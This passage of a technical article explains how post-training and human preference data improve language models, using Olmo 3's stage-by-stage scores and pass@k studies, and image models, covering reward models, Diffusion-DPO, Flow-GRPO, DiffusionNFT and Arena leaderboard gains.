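| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 83% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% |
| MATH level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

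To see how much of this comes from post-training, the team compared the curves with the scores of official base models. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Gains on the other three benchmarks were much smaller, and the pattern held across the full compute range.

The limit on mathematics scores also kept rising with newer models, while on four of the benchmarks a curve fitted to older models still described newer ones well. For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on hard mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models, compared with 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Not all of these gains are due to post-training, since newer models of the same size may also have had more and better pretraining data.

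This is good evidence against the idea that post-training adds about the same small amount everywhere. It is weaker evidence about human feedback, because the 7,000 models went through every kind of post-training, including imitation of stronger models and perhaps practice on questions similar to those in the tests. The compute figures also leave out the compute used for those stronger models. And because the team estimated each limit separately, a single model may not reach all six.

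### Stage by stage in an open model

The Allen Institute for AI published Olmo 3's data and its scores after each training stage, which makes it possible to separate the stages' effects (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through imitation, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, which used automatic checks where the task allowed them. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

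| Test | After imitation | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | After 21 more days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
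| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved chat the most, by 9.5 points. Repeated runs of that test typically vary by a little over one point, so the gain is unlikely to be noise. DPO also helped with mathematics and programming, but it made the model slightly worse at following exact instructions. The 7-billion-parameter version shows the same pattern, gaining 6.7 points in chat and losing about 2 on each of two instruction tests.

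Reinforcement learning more than reversed the loss on instructions, but over the longer run it also erased all of DPO's gain in chat. A developer who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that preference training had not improved chat.

The longer run used 224 chips for three weeks, about 11% as many chip-days as pretraining. That is a far larger share than InstructGPT's post-training took.

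The order of the stages also matters. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than straight after imitation, so part of its gain depends on the preference training before it. Apertus 1.5, one of the models in *Represented but misread* (2026), instead has reinforcement learning before DPO, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe in which each stage starts from the previous stage's model. The gain from any one stage might therefore be quite different at another point in the recipe or in a different recipe.

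The step from base model to imitation looks by far the largest, though its size is uncertain. Olmo 3's score on MATH rose from 43.8% for the base model to 95.6% after imitation, but the developers tested the two in different ways and allowed the later model to write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. Other open models have the same problem. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 76.7 for its base model and 73.2 for its finished one, but the two averages cover different tests, so they don't show whether the model got better or worse.

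Mid-training makes the comparison even less clear. Olmo 3's mid-training included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning. It added only a few percent to the number of training tokens but raised the base model's average score on a group of mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7.

Olmo 3 Think's results also suggest that the mathematics limit in Zhang and colleagues' table is too low. The model's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 3.1 version scores 96.2% on the full MATH benchmark. Roughly a quarter of the benchmark's problems are level 5. Even if all the model's mistakes were on level 5 problems, it would have solved about 85% of them, compared with the estimated limit of 54%.

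### How much of this came from people

Very little of Olmo 3's gain came from people judging answers. In the imitation stage, the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote most of the 2.25 million example answers. Fewer than 4% of the prompts came from the WildChat and OpenAssistant collections.

The preference pairs were also mostly artificial. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Think model learned from about 200,000 pairs made by Delta Learning, a method that pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. Nobody has to judge the answers, because the developer assumes the stronger model's is better. The conversational version of Olmo 3 added pairs judged by a GPT model.

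Olmo 3 therefore shows what training on preference pairs can do, but not what human preferences contribute. InstructGPT is much older but remains better evidence of their contribution, because people made its comparisons and judged the results.

### New abilities and better use of old ones

A model's test score can rise without the model learning anything about the subject. On MMLU, a model has to reply with the letter of the correct option, which is hard for small models. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, cites a small model that did no better than guessing until it had trained on 6 trillion tokens. Another version of the test measures the probability the model gives to the text of the correct answer. Scores on that version level off much earlier in training, so the model had much of the knowledge before it could answer by letter.

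Instruction tuning can teach small models to handle MMLU's multiple-choice format if they didn't learn it in pretraining. The Gamayun team found that it raised MMLU scores considerably for small models with relatively little pretraining, such as Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B. It made little or no difference for small models pretrained on more than 10 trillion tokens, because they had already learned to handle the format.

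Something similar seems to have happened when Ettinger and colleagues chose examples for the imitation stage. They started with 100,000 reasoning examples and tried adding up to 100,000 of one other kind, using an earlier Olmo model.

| Training examples | AlpacaEval | IFEval | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 19.0 | 35.7 | 74.6 | 52.4 |
| Plus answers to WildChat and OpenAssistant prompts | 38.5 | 48.8 | 74.0 | 58.3 |
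| Plus examples of following exact instructions | 34.2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 64.1 |

The chat prompts doubled the model's chat score but did not improve its mathematics score. The instruction examples raised its MMLU score by almost 12 points. That would be surprising if MMLU measured only knowledge, because the examples teach skills such as keeping to a word limit. Most likely, the model had already learned many of the answers but was failing to give them in the required form.

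In mathematics, researchers try to separate new abilities from old ones by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of a model's k attempts at a problem is right. If a base model solves a problem in 5% of attempts, its pass@32 is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Training that raises the success rate to 60% makes the model far more useful but doesn't give it a new ability. Several research groups have argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve, because it raises pass@1 but not pass@k for large k.

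Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested this on a 1-billion-parameter model they had pretrained on 50 billion tokens of text. They saved copies of the model during pretraining and trained each in three ways: by imitating one worked solution per problem, by reinforcement learning with known answers, and by imitation followed by reinforcement learning. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, reinforcement learning after imitation raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, as the sceptics would predict. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, both rose. This suggests that imitating a single solution had narrowed the range of approaches the model would try.

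More varied demonstrations largely removed the problem. With about 23 solutions for each math problem, imitation alone beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. But whether it used one solution per problem or many, imitation lowered the average score on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left those scores essentially unchanged.

Pretraining still limited how much reinforcement learning could improve the model. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning directly on the base model worked less well than it had on the easy ones. A model four times the size started from a higher score but did not gain more. Adding 10 billion tokens of text heavy in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain substantially larger. This makes credit hard to divide between the two stages, because the same post-training helps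 more after better pretraining. The experiment used small models and only mathematics, so the balance may be different in a large general model.

These findings are fairly consistent with the InstructGPT results. The best-supported benefit of people's preference judgments is more helpful answers, which fit the request, keep to its constraints and contain less made-up information. The large gains in mathematics and exact instruction following also benefit users, but in the best-documented recent model they came mostly from imitating other models and from automatically checked practice, which depends on human feedback mainly in the broad sense. On knowledge tests, post-training mostly helps a model use what it learned in pretraining.

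## How do human preferences train an image model?

RLHF and DPO both use the probability of an answer under the language model, which is easy to calculate because the model gives a probability for every token. An image model gives no such probability for a finished picture, so researchers have had to adapt the text methods or replace them.

### From noise to an image

Most image models today are diffusion models or flow models, two closely related types that learn to remove noise. A flow model such as Qwen-Image-2.0 is pretrained on noisy pictures xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, where x₀ is the image and ε is the noise, and learns to predict the velocity v = ε − x₀. The velocity points from the image towards the noise, so moving the opposite way leads back to the image. Older diffusion models mix image and noise in different proportions and usually predict the noise itself.

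Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4. Halfway between them, at t = 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −1.2. Moving back by half the velocity gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original brightness. One step would be enough if the prediction were perfect. But a very noisy picture could have come from many images, and the network's best prediction is an average over them, so a single large step produces a blur. The model therefore takes a small step, makes a new prediction from the slightly cleaner picture, and repeats this perhaps 40 times. At every step, the prompt narrows down which images are possible.

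### Why the probability of an image is hard to compute

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities. A flow model's steps involve no randomness after the starting noise, so each starting noise leads to exactly one image. Calculating the probability of that image requires tracing it back to its noise and measuring how much each step stretched or squeezed the space around it. This space has one dimension for every number in the image, often tens of thousands even after compression, so the calculation takes a great deal of computation.

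Some diffusion models add fresh noise at every step, so they can reach the same image by countless paths. The image's probability is a sum over all these paths, and *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can only approximate it. The methods used for text therefore can't be applied directly, because RLHF raises the probability of answers that score well, and DPO compares an answer's probability with its probability under the starting model.

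### Fine-tuning on hand-picked images

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem because it trains the model to remove noise, just as pretraining does, but on better pictures. *Emu*, a 2023 paper by Dai, Hou and colleagues at Meta, showed that 2,000 images can be enough to fine-tune a model pretrained on 1.1 billion captioned images.

Most of the work went into choosing the 2,000 images. Automatic filters cut billions of images to 200,000, partly using signals such as the number of likes. Trained annotators reduced these to 20,000, and specialists who understood photography picked the final set. The specialists followed guidelines on composition, lighting, colour and background, and judged whether each picture was among the best they had ever seen of its subject. Fine-tuning ran for at most 15,000 steps of 64 images, or up to 480 passes through the set. The team stopped while the loss was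 still falling, because longer training would have narrowed the range of images the model could generate.

Annotators found the fine-tuned model's images more attractive than the pretrained model's 82.9% of the time on a standard set of prompts, and 91.2% of the time on prompts based on real users' requests. The fine-tuned model's images also matched the prompts better, but by a smaller margin. Dai and colleagues argue that the pretrained model could already make beautiful images and that fine-tuning taught it to do so consistently. *LIMA* made much the same argument about language models.

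Annotators judged beauty by guidelines to favour vivid colours and avoid monochrome pictures. The team acknowledges that its criteria are subjective and depend on culture. A model trained on a different 2,000 images might better serve a user who wants a muted black-and-white portrait.

Some fine-tuning sets are larger. *NextStep-1* (2025) describes one with 5 million samples, including pictures selected by people, output from other models, and examples of image editing. But a fine-tuning set of any size contains only examples to imitate, so a model needs comparisons or scores to learn what people dislike.

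### Who voted, and on what

A reward model for images takes a prompt and a picture and gives a score. Developers fit it to votes with the same Bradley-Terry formula they use for text. Four public reward models appear often in research on image generation.

| Reward model | Who judged | What they judged | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Annotators hired through a data company | 4 to 9 images for each prompt, from a public collection of users' prompts and images | 136,892 pairs for 8,878 prompts |
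| PickScore (2023) | 4,375 users of a free web app | Two images made from the user's own prompt | 583,747 training examples |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 57 contractors, including 7 quality checkers | Images from nine models, and ordinary photographs | 798,090 choices among 433,760 images |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, plus users of the image service Midjourney | Images from 16 models, and high-quality photographs | 1.17 million pairs from 1.08 million images |

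These counts overstate the number of separate judgments. For the HPSv2 training set, one person ranked each group of four images, which gives six pairs (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023, *Human Preference Score v2*). The 645,090 training choices therefore come from 107,515 rankings. The ImageReward pairs also come from rankings.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app, described in *Pick-a-Pic*, to collect the PickScore data. Users typed a prompt, chose between two images and saw a new image in place of the one they rejected. They could judge whether a picture matched what they had in mind, which a hired annotator can't do. But the app's makers had less control over the data. Wu and colleagues calculate that 34.9% of the examples come from prompts repeated more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues gave repeated prompts less weight in training to limit their effect.

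Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, tested annotators before hiring them by comparing their choices with those of 20 professional artists. Of the annotated pairs, they trained only on those where agreement was very high. This removes many mistakes, but it also removes close calls on which people with different tastes would disagree. The votes from Midjourney didn't go through this process, since each user had picked a favourite from four images.

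PickScore shows how simple a reward model can be. It starts from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn text and images into lists of numbers, and multiplies the two lists together:

score = T · (E_text(prompt) · E_image(picture)),

where E_text and E_image are the two lists and T is a scaling constant. Training took less than an hour on eight chips. The finished model predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people who saw the same prompts and pictures. Random guessing scored 56.8%, because the measure gives partial credit for ties. The human judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and didn't know what the users had wanted. Even so, the small gap above guessing suggests that preferences for images are hard to predict from the prompt alone.

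Reward models also score images differently depending on who voted and how the models were trained. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright images with vivid colours and a lot of detail, while PickScore tends to do the opposite. A developer's choice of reward model therefore also affects the style of the images that the trained model produces.

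The most direct way to use a reward model is to adjust the image model's parameters to raise the score. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method reward feedback learning (ReFL). ReFL stops the image model late in generation, at a random point after step 30 of 40, and has it predict the finished picture. The reward model scores the prediction, and training passes the correction back through both networks to adjust the image model. Earlier in generation, the scores of good and bad pictures are too similar to be useful.

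ReFL needs a reward model whose inner workings the developer can access. It can't learn from a score from a person or a simple rule, because there is no network to pass the correction back through. The next three methods don't have this restriction.

### Diffusion-DPO

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, describes Diffusion-DPO as an extension of DPO for text. It replaces the unknown probability of an image with something easy to measure, which is how well the model removes noise from it. The developer adds noise to both images in a preference pair and calculates the error E = ‖v_predicted − v‖² for each. A low error suggests that the model is relatively likely to produce such an image. The loss is

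−log σ(−β[(E_w − E_w,ref) − (E_l − E_l,ref)]),

where w is the image that won, l is the one that lost, and "ref" marks the errors of the frozen starting model. Training lowers the error on the winner compared with the starting model and raises it on the loser.

Suppose the starting model has an error of 0.5000 on both images, and training changes the errors to 0.4998 for the winner and 0.5002 for the loser. The term in square brackets is then −0.0004. If β is 2,000, the value Shen and colleagues used for image editing, the predicted chance that the winner beats the loser rises from 50% to σ(0.8), or 69%. β is thousands of times larger here than in the text examples because the changes in error are so small.

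Diffusion-DPO saves compute because it trains on existing images and needs no reward model. But the error only approximates the probability, and Zheng and colleagues argue that this adds a systematic bias. As with DPO for text, the loss can also fall while the model's error on the winning image rises.

### Flow-GRPO and groups of images

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning method that researchers first developed for language models. The model produces several outputs for one prompt, and each output's signal depends on how its score compares with the others. To bring it to flow models, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, first had to make the steps random, so that one starting point could lead to different images and each step would have a probability. The new step is

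x_next = xₜ − Δt · (v + σ²ε̂/(2t)) + σ√Δt · z.

Here v is the predicted velocity, ε̂ = xₜ + (1 − t)v is the model's estimate of the noise in the picture, z is fresh random noise, and σ sets how much to add. The ordinary step would be xₜ − Δt · v. The new step removes a little more of the old noise and adds fresh noise in its place. In theory, the two amounts balance, so the model still produces the same range of images.

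The outcome of each step now follows a bell curve around a known centre, so its probability is easy to calculate. Training never needs the probability of the finished image, only those of the steps that led to it. Each image in the group gets an advantage,

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores),

and training makes the steps behind an image more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. A KL penalty keeps the model close to where it started. When Liu and colleagues left the penalty out while training on PickScore, image quality held up but the pictures became much less varied.

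Suppose a model makes four pictures of a corgi reading a newspaper, and a reward model scores them. The scores have a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 0.67.

| Picture | Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 | +0.7 | +1.04 |
| B | 9.8 | +0.3 | +0.45 |
| C | 9.6 | +0.1 | +0.15 |
| D | 8.4 | −1.1 | −1.64 |

Training mostly pushes the model towards A and away from D, and C has little effect. If all four scores were 5 points higher, the advantages would be the same, which helps because some prompts are easier to illustrate well than others.

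Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences in score. If the differences were a hundred times smaller, with A at 9.507 and D at 9.489, the advantages would be the same, even though the pictures would be practically equal in quality. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an illusory advantage and blame it for training that raises scores while the pictures get worse. They replace the scores with win rates from a model that compares every pair of pictures in the group. A narrow win still counts as a full win, so the benefit depends on the comparisons being more reliable than the scores.

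The reward can also come from automatic checks instead of human votes. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using checks of the number, colour and position of objects, and raised its accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a test of those same properties. These checks are the image counterpart of the verifiable rewards used for mathematics and programming.

Generating groups of images takes a lot of computing, so Liu and colleagues used 10 noise-removal steps in training and the usual 40 afterwards. In *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further by generating only two outputs per prompt. The two outputs start from the same noise and differ only in which parts of the picture the network can draw on at a few steps. Training a video model this way took 24.1 GPU-hours, compared with 75.4 for Flow-GRPO.

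### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT also has the model generate a group of images and scores them, but it ignores the steps that produced them. It adds new noise to the finished images and trains on them much as in pretraining. Each image gets a weight r between 0 and 1:

r = ½ + ½ · clip((R − mean of the group's scores) / Z, −1, 1),

where Z is a scaling constant and "clip" cuts off anything outside the range from −1 to 1. Zheng and colleagues then combine the velocity predictions of the model in training, v_new, and of the model that made the images, v_old:

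v⁺ = (1 − β)v_old + βv_new

v⁻ = (1 + β)v_old − βv_new

The loss is r‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − r)‖v⁻ − v‖², where v is the true velocity for the noisy image.

The negative prediction v⁻ mirrors the positive one, so when training moves v_new in some direction, v⁻ moves the opposite way. Making v⁻ accurate for a bad image therefore pushes the model away from that image. For a single noisy image and β = 1, the loss is lowest when the new prediction has moved a fraction 2r − 1 of the way from the old prediction to the true velocity.

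With Z set to 2, the four corgi pictures get weights of about 0.68, 0.58, 0.53 and 0.23. The ideal moves are 35%, 15% and 5% of the way towards A, B and C, and 55% in the opposite direction for D. If Z stays fixed and the scores are almost equal, all four weights are close to 0.5 and the model hardly changes. A fixed Z therefore doesn't inflate tiny differences, whereas Flow-GRPO does. In practice, the network learns from many images and noise levels at once, so it doesn't make the ideal move for any single picture.

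DiffusionNFT needs the bad images as well as the good ones, because the model collapsed when Zheng and colleagues trained it only on the good ones. They also report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO on four tasks. On GenEval it reached 98% within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 95%. DiffusionNFT is also convenient, since the developer can generate images by any method and needs to keep only the finished pictures.

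### Corrections for images

A vote between two pictures doesn't show why one lost. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should have the number 42 on its chest. One picture may win because its number is legible, but the two also differ in pose, lighting and background. Diffusion-DPO spreads the credit for the win over the whole picture.

ToPO tries to find the relevant area without asking people where it is. It adds the same noise to both pictures and gives more weight to places where the starting model's errors differ between the two, especially places that relate to words in the prompt. In a blind test, people preferred the resulting model's images to those of a model trained with ordinary Diffusion-DPO in 63% to 71% of comparisons.

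People can also mark specific flaws. *Z-Image* (2025), a report on an open image model, describes raters who click on the parts of a request that the picture fails to satisfy. This is more specific than a vote and probably not much slower. Marking flaws in the picture takes longer. For *ImagenWorld* (2026), 22 annotators spent 30 to 90 seconds on each annotation. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, first listed possible problems. Annotators then ticked the real ones or drew boxes around any it had missed. The researchers used these marks to evaluate models, but a developer could train a reward model on similar data.

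Misspelled words are the easiest flaw to correct automatically, because the prompt contains the right answer. In Flow-GRPO, the reward for a sign is 1 − (number of edits needed)/(number of letters requested), with a minimum of zero. A sign that should read OPEN but reads OPFN needs one edit to its four letters and scores 0.75. Training with this reward raised the text accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 59% to 92%. *Z-Image* instead builds preference pairs from a correctly spelled image (chosen) and a misspelled one (rejected). A vision-language model prepares the pairs and people check them.

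Developers usually use before-and-after pictures to teach a model to edit images on request. A typical example contains a picture, an instruction such as "remove the lamp post", and the edited result. The first picture is not normally one of the model's own mistakes, so the example is a demonstration rather than a correction. It counts as human feedback only in the broad sense, and only if a person made it.

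For some prompts, the Qwen-Image team had a reference picture showing a good result, which is a closer equivalent to a corrected draft. If the model's attempts clearly differed from the reference, annotators marked the worst attempt as rejected, and the reference could serve as the chosen image (*Qwen-Image Technical Report*). As with edited text, the reference may contain details the prompt never mentioned.

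Filling in a missing part of a picture gives another kind of local comparison, because the candidates differ mainly in the filled area. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen and colleagues generated 16 versions of each missing part and trained on the best and worst with Diffusion-DPO. They chose these pairs using reward models, so people's judgments entered only through the votes used to train some of those models.

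### What current image models use

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe all of these methods, often several for one model. Most of Qwen-Image's preference training used DPO, with annotators picking the best and worst of several images for each prompt. A smaller round of refinement then used GRPO. According to the report, GRPO had the smaller role because it takes more computation, since it has to generate and score new images throughout training.

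*HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) reports that DPO reduced distortions and other visual defects, and that a variant of GRPO then improved realism, visual appeal and how closely the images matched the prompt. Two further methods made the images clearer and more realistic. *NextStep-1* describes only DPO after fine-tuning, with 16 candidate images per prompt.

ByteDance's Seedream models put more emphasis on reward models. *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes 1 million prompts and a combined annotation procedure that covers appearance, text and match with the prompt, so that a single reward model learns to judge all three. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) keeps the human feedback stage after fine-tuning. ReFL is also still in use. *DreamLite* (2026), a small model for phones, was tuned directly on HPSv3 scores, with a cutoff to discourage it from exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

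In 2026, GRPO and DiffusionNFT are prominent methods. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes GRPO with separate rewards for spelling, looks, instruction following and reasoning. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes an adapted GRPO, with a separate set of human annotations for each quality it rewards. *SeFi-Image* (2026) uses DiffusionNFT, as does *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, whose reward model learned from about 5 million Arena votes.

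The name of a method doesn't show how much of the feedback came from people. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) uses direct preference optimization (DPO), but the preferred images were selected using automatic scorers such as PickScore. For *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), the team trained a reward model without collecting any votes. They assumed that real pictures from the fine-tuning set were better than images from the fine-tuned model, which were in turn better than images from the pretrained model.

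## How much do human preferences improve image models?

The most detailed recent measurement comes from the company that runs the Arena leaderboard. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues further trained two publicly downloadable image models on a mixture of human votes and automatic checks, then entered them on the leaderboard. FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points and Ideogram-4 gained 20.

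Both models were already in public use. Their starting scores include the effect of any preference training their developers had done, so the experiment measures what a further round adds.

### Votes, checklists and vetoes

The team adapted the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B into a reward model and trained it on about 5 million votes. Arena's users cast these votes between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 models. Before training, the team removed careless voters and poor prompts.

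Votes reflect how much people like a picture overall, but are a weak guide to whether it contains everything in a long prompt. The team therefore used a Gemini model to turn 10,000 prompts from Arena users into about 182,000 yes-or-no questions. One user requested a colouring page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, and the questions include whether there are cassettes and whether they are part of the mandala. If there are no cassettes, both answers count as no. Another copy of Qwen3.6-27B answers the questions for each picture, and the share of yes answers is the faithfulness score.

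A model trained on votes and faithfulness to the prompt tends to clutter the picture with extra objects that make the requested ones easier to recognise. A second checklist penalises unwanted additions, but only for the 31% of prompts that a Gemini model classed as strict. A prompt for a spaceship "with no background" is strict, while one for a cat in red moccasins is not, because it allows added scenery.

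Ban and colleagues then examined 205 failures of the first trained model. Two faults kept appearing: garbled text that nobody had requested, and a photographic look in pictures that should have been illustrations. They built a detector for each and gave it a veto over the preference score. Before adding the scores together, they rescaled each one by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The total for a picture is

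R = z_pref − v · max(z_pref, 0) + z_faith + g · z_constraint,

where the three z terms are the rescaled scores for preference, faithfulness and unwanted additions. g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for others, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 if not.

Suppose a picture for an open-ended prompt scores 1.5 on preference and 0.5 on faithfulness, for a total of 2. If it contains garbled text, the veto removes the 1.5 and leaves 0.5. A clean picture gets no bonus, so the model can't raise its reward just by avoiding the two faults. With the veto, the trained model beat the original in 63% of comparisons. When the team instead added the detectors' results to the sum as another score, the trained model won 53%.

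Training used DiffusionNFT. Each run for FLUX.2-dev generated up to 172,800 pictures, and models scored all of them. The final version uses the average of the parameter changes from two runs, one with the detectors and one without.

### From points to win rates

| Model | Score before | Score after | Gain | Expected win rate over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1132.8 ± 14 | 1202 ± 13 | 69 | 60% |
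| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | 20 | 53% |

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gain for FLUX.2-dev has a margin of about 19 points, which puts the win rate between 57% and 62%. The gain for Ideogram-4 is only about one and a half times its margin of 14 points, so it is probably real but could be as small as 6 points, which hardly anyone would notice.

Direct comparisons might be more one-sided than these figures. Bakshi and colleagues found that, for text, ratings understate how often people prefer the better of two versions of the same model. If the same is true for images, FLUX.2-dev's 60% would rise to about 63%.

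FLUX.2-dev's gain of 69 points is close to what a large developer gets from a new release. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the previous version. The highest score on the leaderboard was 1264 in December 2025, according to *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) by LMArena, now called Arena. By late November 2026 it had reached 1430, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. FLUX.2-dev's gain is therefore about 40% of the rise in the top score over a year. But FLUX.2-dev started well behind, and catching up is probably easier than raising the top score. Ideogram-4 started higher and gained much less.

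### Votes alone barely helped

Before the public test, Ban and colleagues had two language models compare each trained version of FLUX.2-dev with the original on 1,000 prompts. They checked each training run at five points and kept the best of the five, which slightly inflates all the results.

| Rewards used in training | Win rate, judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Win rate, judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
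| Votes only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Votes and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| The same, with the penalty for additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models | 66.0% | 57.2% |

At its best, the model trained on votes alone won 50.7% of comparisons with the original model, with a margin of 48.0% to 53.3%, so the training may have helped slightly at first or not at all. With more training, the reward kept rising while the pictures got worse. They were still at least as attractive as the original model's, but they left out more and more of what was in the prompt. On Ideogram-4, training on votes alone made the model much worse, and it won only 27% of comparisons.

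An older mixture of rewards, published with DiffusionNFT, did even worse. It combines PickScore and HPSv2 with automatic checks of objects and spelling. Training FLUX.2-dev with it produced a model that won 29% of comparisons. A reward that improves an older, weaker image model can evidently harm a strong one.

The votes were still important when combined with the faithfulness reward. Adding them to the original model's training gains 0.7 percentage points over an even contest, but adding them to a model trained on faithfulness gains 22.3. Neither number is the votes' true share of the improvement, because each reward limits the damage that the other does alone.

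A cleaner test keeps the checklists fixed and changes only the number of votes used to train the reward model. The trained FLUX.2-dev won 53.7% of comparisons with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000, and 64.2% with the full set. Going from 10,000 votes to the full set therefore raised the win rate by about 10 percentage points. The small gain from 100,000 to 500,000 could easily be noise, since the team trained only one model at each size.

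### The gap to nano-banana-2

Google's commercial model nano-banana-2 had an Arena score of 1261, which was 128 points above the original FLUX.2-dev. The new training closed 54% of that gap and cut nano-banana-2's expected win rate against FLUX.2-dev from 68% to 58%. The experiment can't establish that human preferences account for about half the difference between an open model and a leading commercial one.

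Arena's users supplied the training votes, the training prompts and the final judgments. A model trained on one group's taste should do better with that group than with other people. Other results from the team suggest that most of the gain would carry over. When they replaced their reward model with PickScore, which was trained on the preferences of a different app's users, the final recipe still won 62.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 62.3% of those judged by GPT-5.4. On 791 prompts from outside Arena, the main version won 60.1% of comparisons. But models judged all of these comparisons, so the effect on people outside Arena is still unknown.

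Models also wrote and applied the checklists, and votes alone brought almost no improvement, so at least some of the 69 points came from AI feedback. Google may also have trained nano-banana-2 on human preferences, in which case the gap is between two models that were both trained with feedback.

The share of the gap closed also depends on the rival chosen. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 2, released in April 2026, ranked first on Arena, but Ban and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. It scored 1382 in late November, according to IT之家. Measured against that score, the same training closed only about 28% of the gap. Scores from different months are only roughly comparable, although Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro's score changed by just one point between September and November.

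### Earlier results

The largest gains come from the first round of post-training. Meta's Emu had an 82.9% win rate against its pretrained version, which would correspond to a lead of about 275 Arena points, four times FLUX.2-dev's gain. But that comparison judged only visual appeal, and the hand-picked images used to fine-tune Emu count as human feedback only in the broad sense.

Preference pairs came next, when Wallace and colleagues introduced Diffusion-DPO in 2023 and applied it to SDXL, a widely used open model. In *Curriculum-DPO++*, Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2026) summarise the result as an improvement in subjective qualities such as visual appeal and match with the prompt. In their own tests of later variants, they measure human preference with HPSv2, an automated score, instead of asking people. This practice is common in research on image models, and it makes many published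 gains hard to interpret, because a model can learn to raise such a score without making pictures that people like more.

Reinforcement learning can also produce images that people prefer without using human preference data in the reward. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trained a model with a reward based on DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and a set of reference pictures. People preferred its output to that of a model fine-tuned by imitation in over 70% of comparisons, for both looks and image quality.

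Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured the benefit instead as the number of pictures from the original model that one picture from the trained model replaces. The trained model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO with automatic checks of objects, so training again used no preference votes. Most of the 398 prompts did not specify where objects should be. For these, one picture from the trained model was correct about as often as a person found a correct picture by looking through up to three from the original model. For prompts that did specify positions, one picture from the trained model was correct for 92% of prompts, while people found a correct picture among eight from the original model for only 52%.

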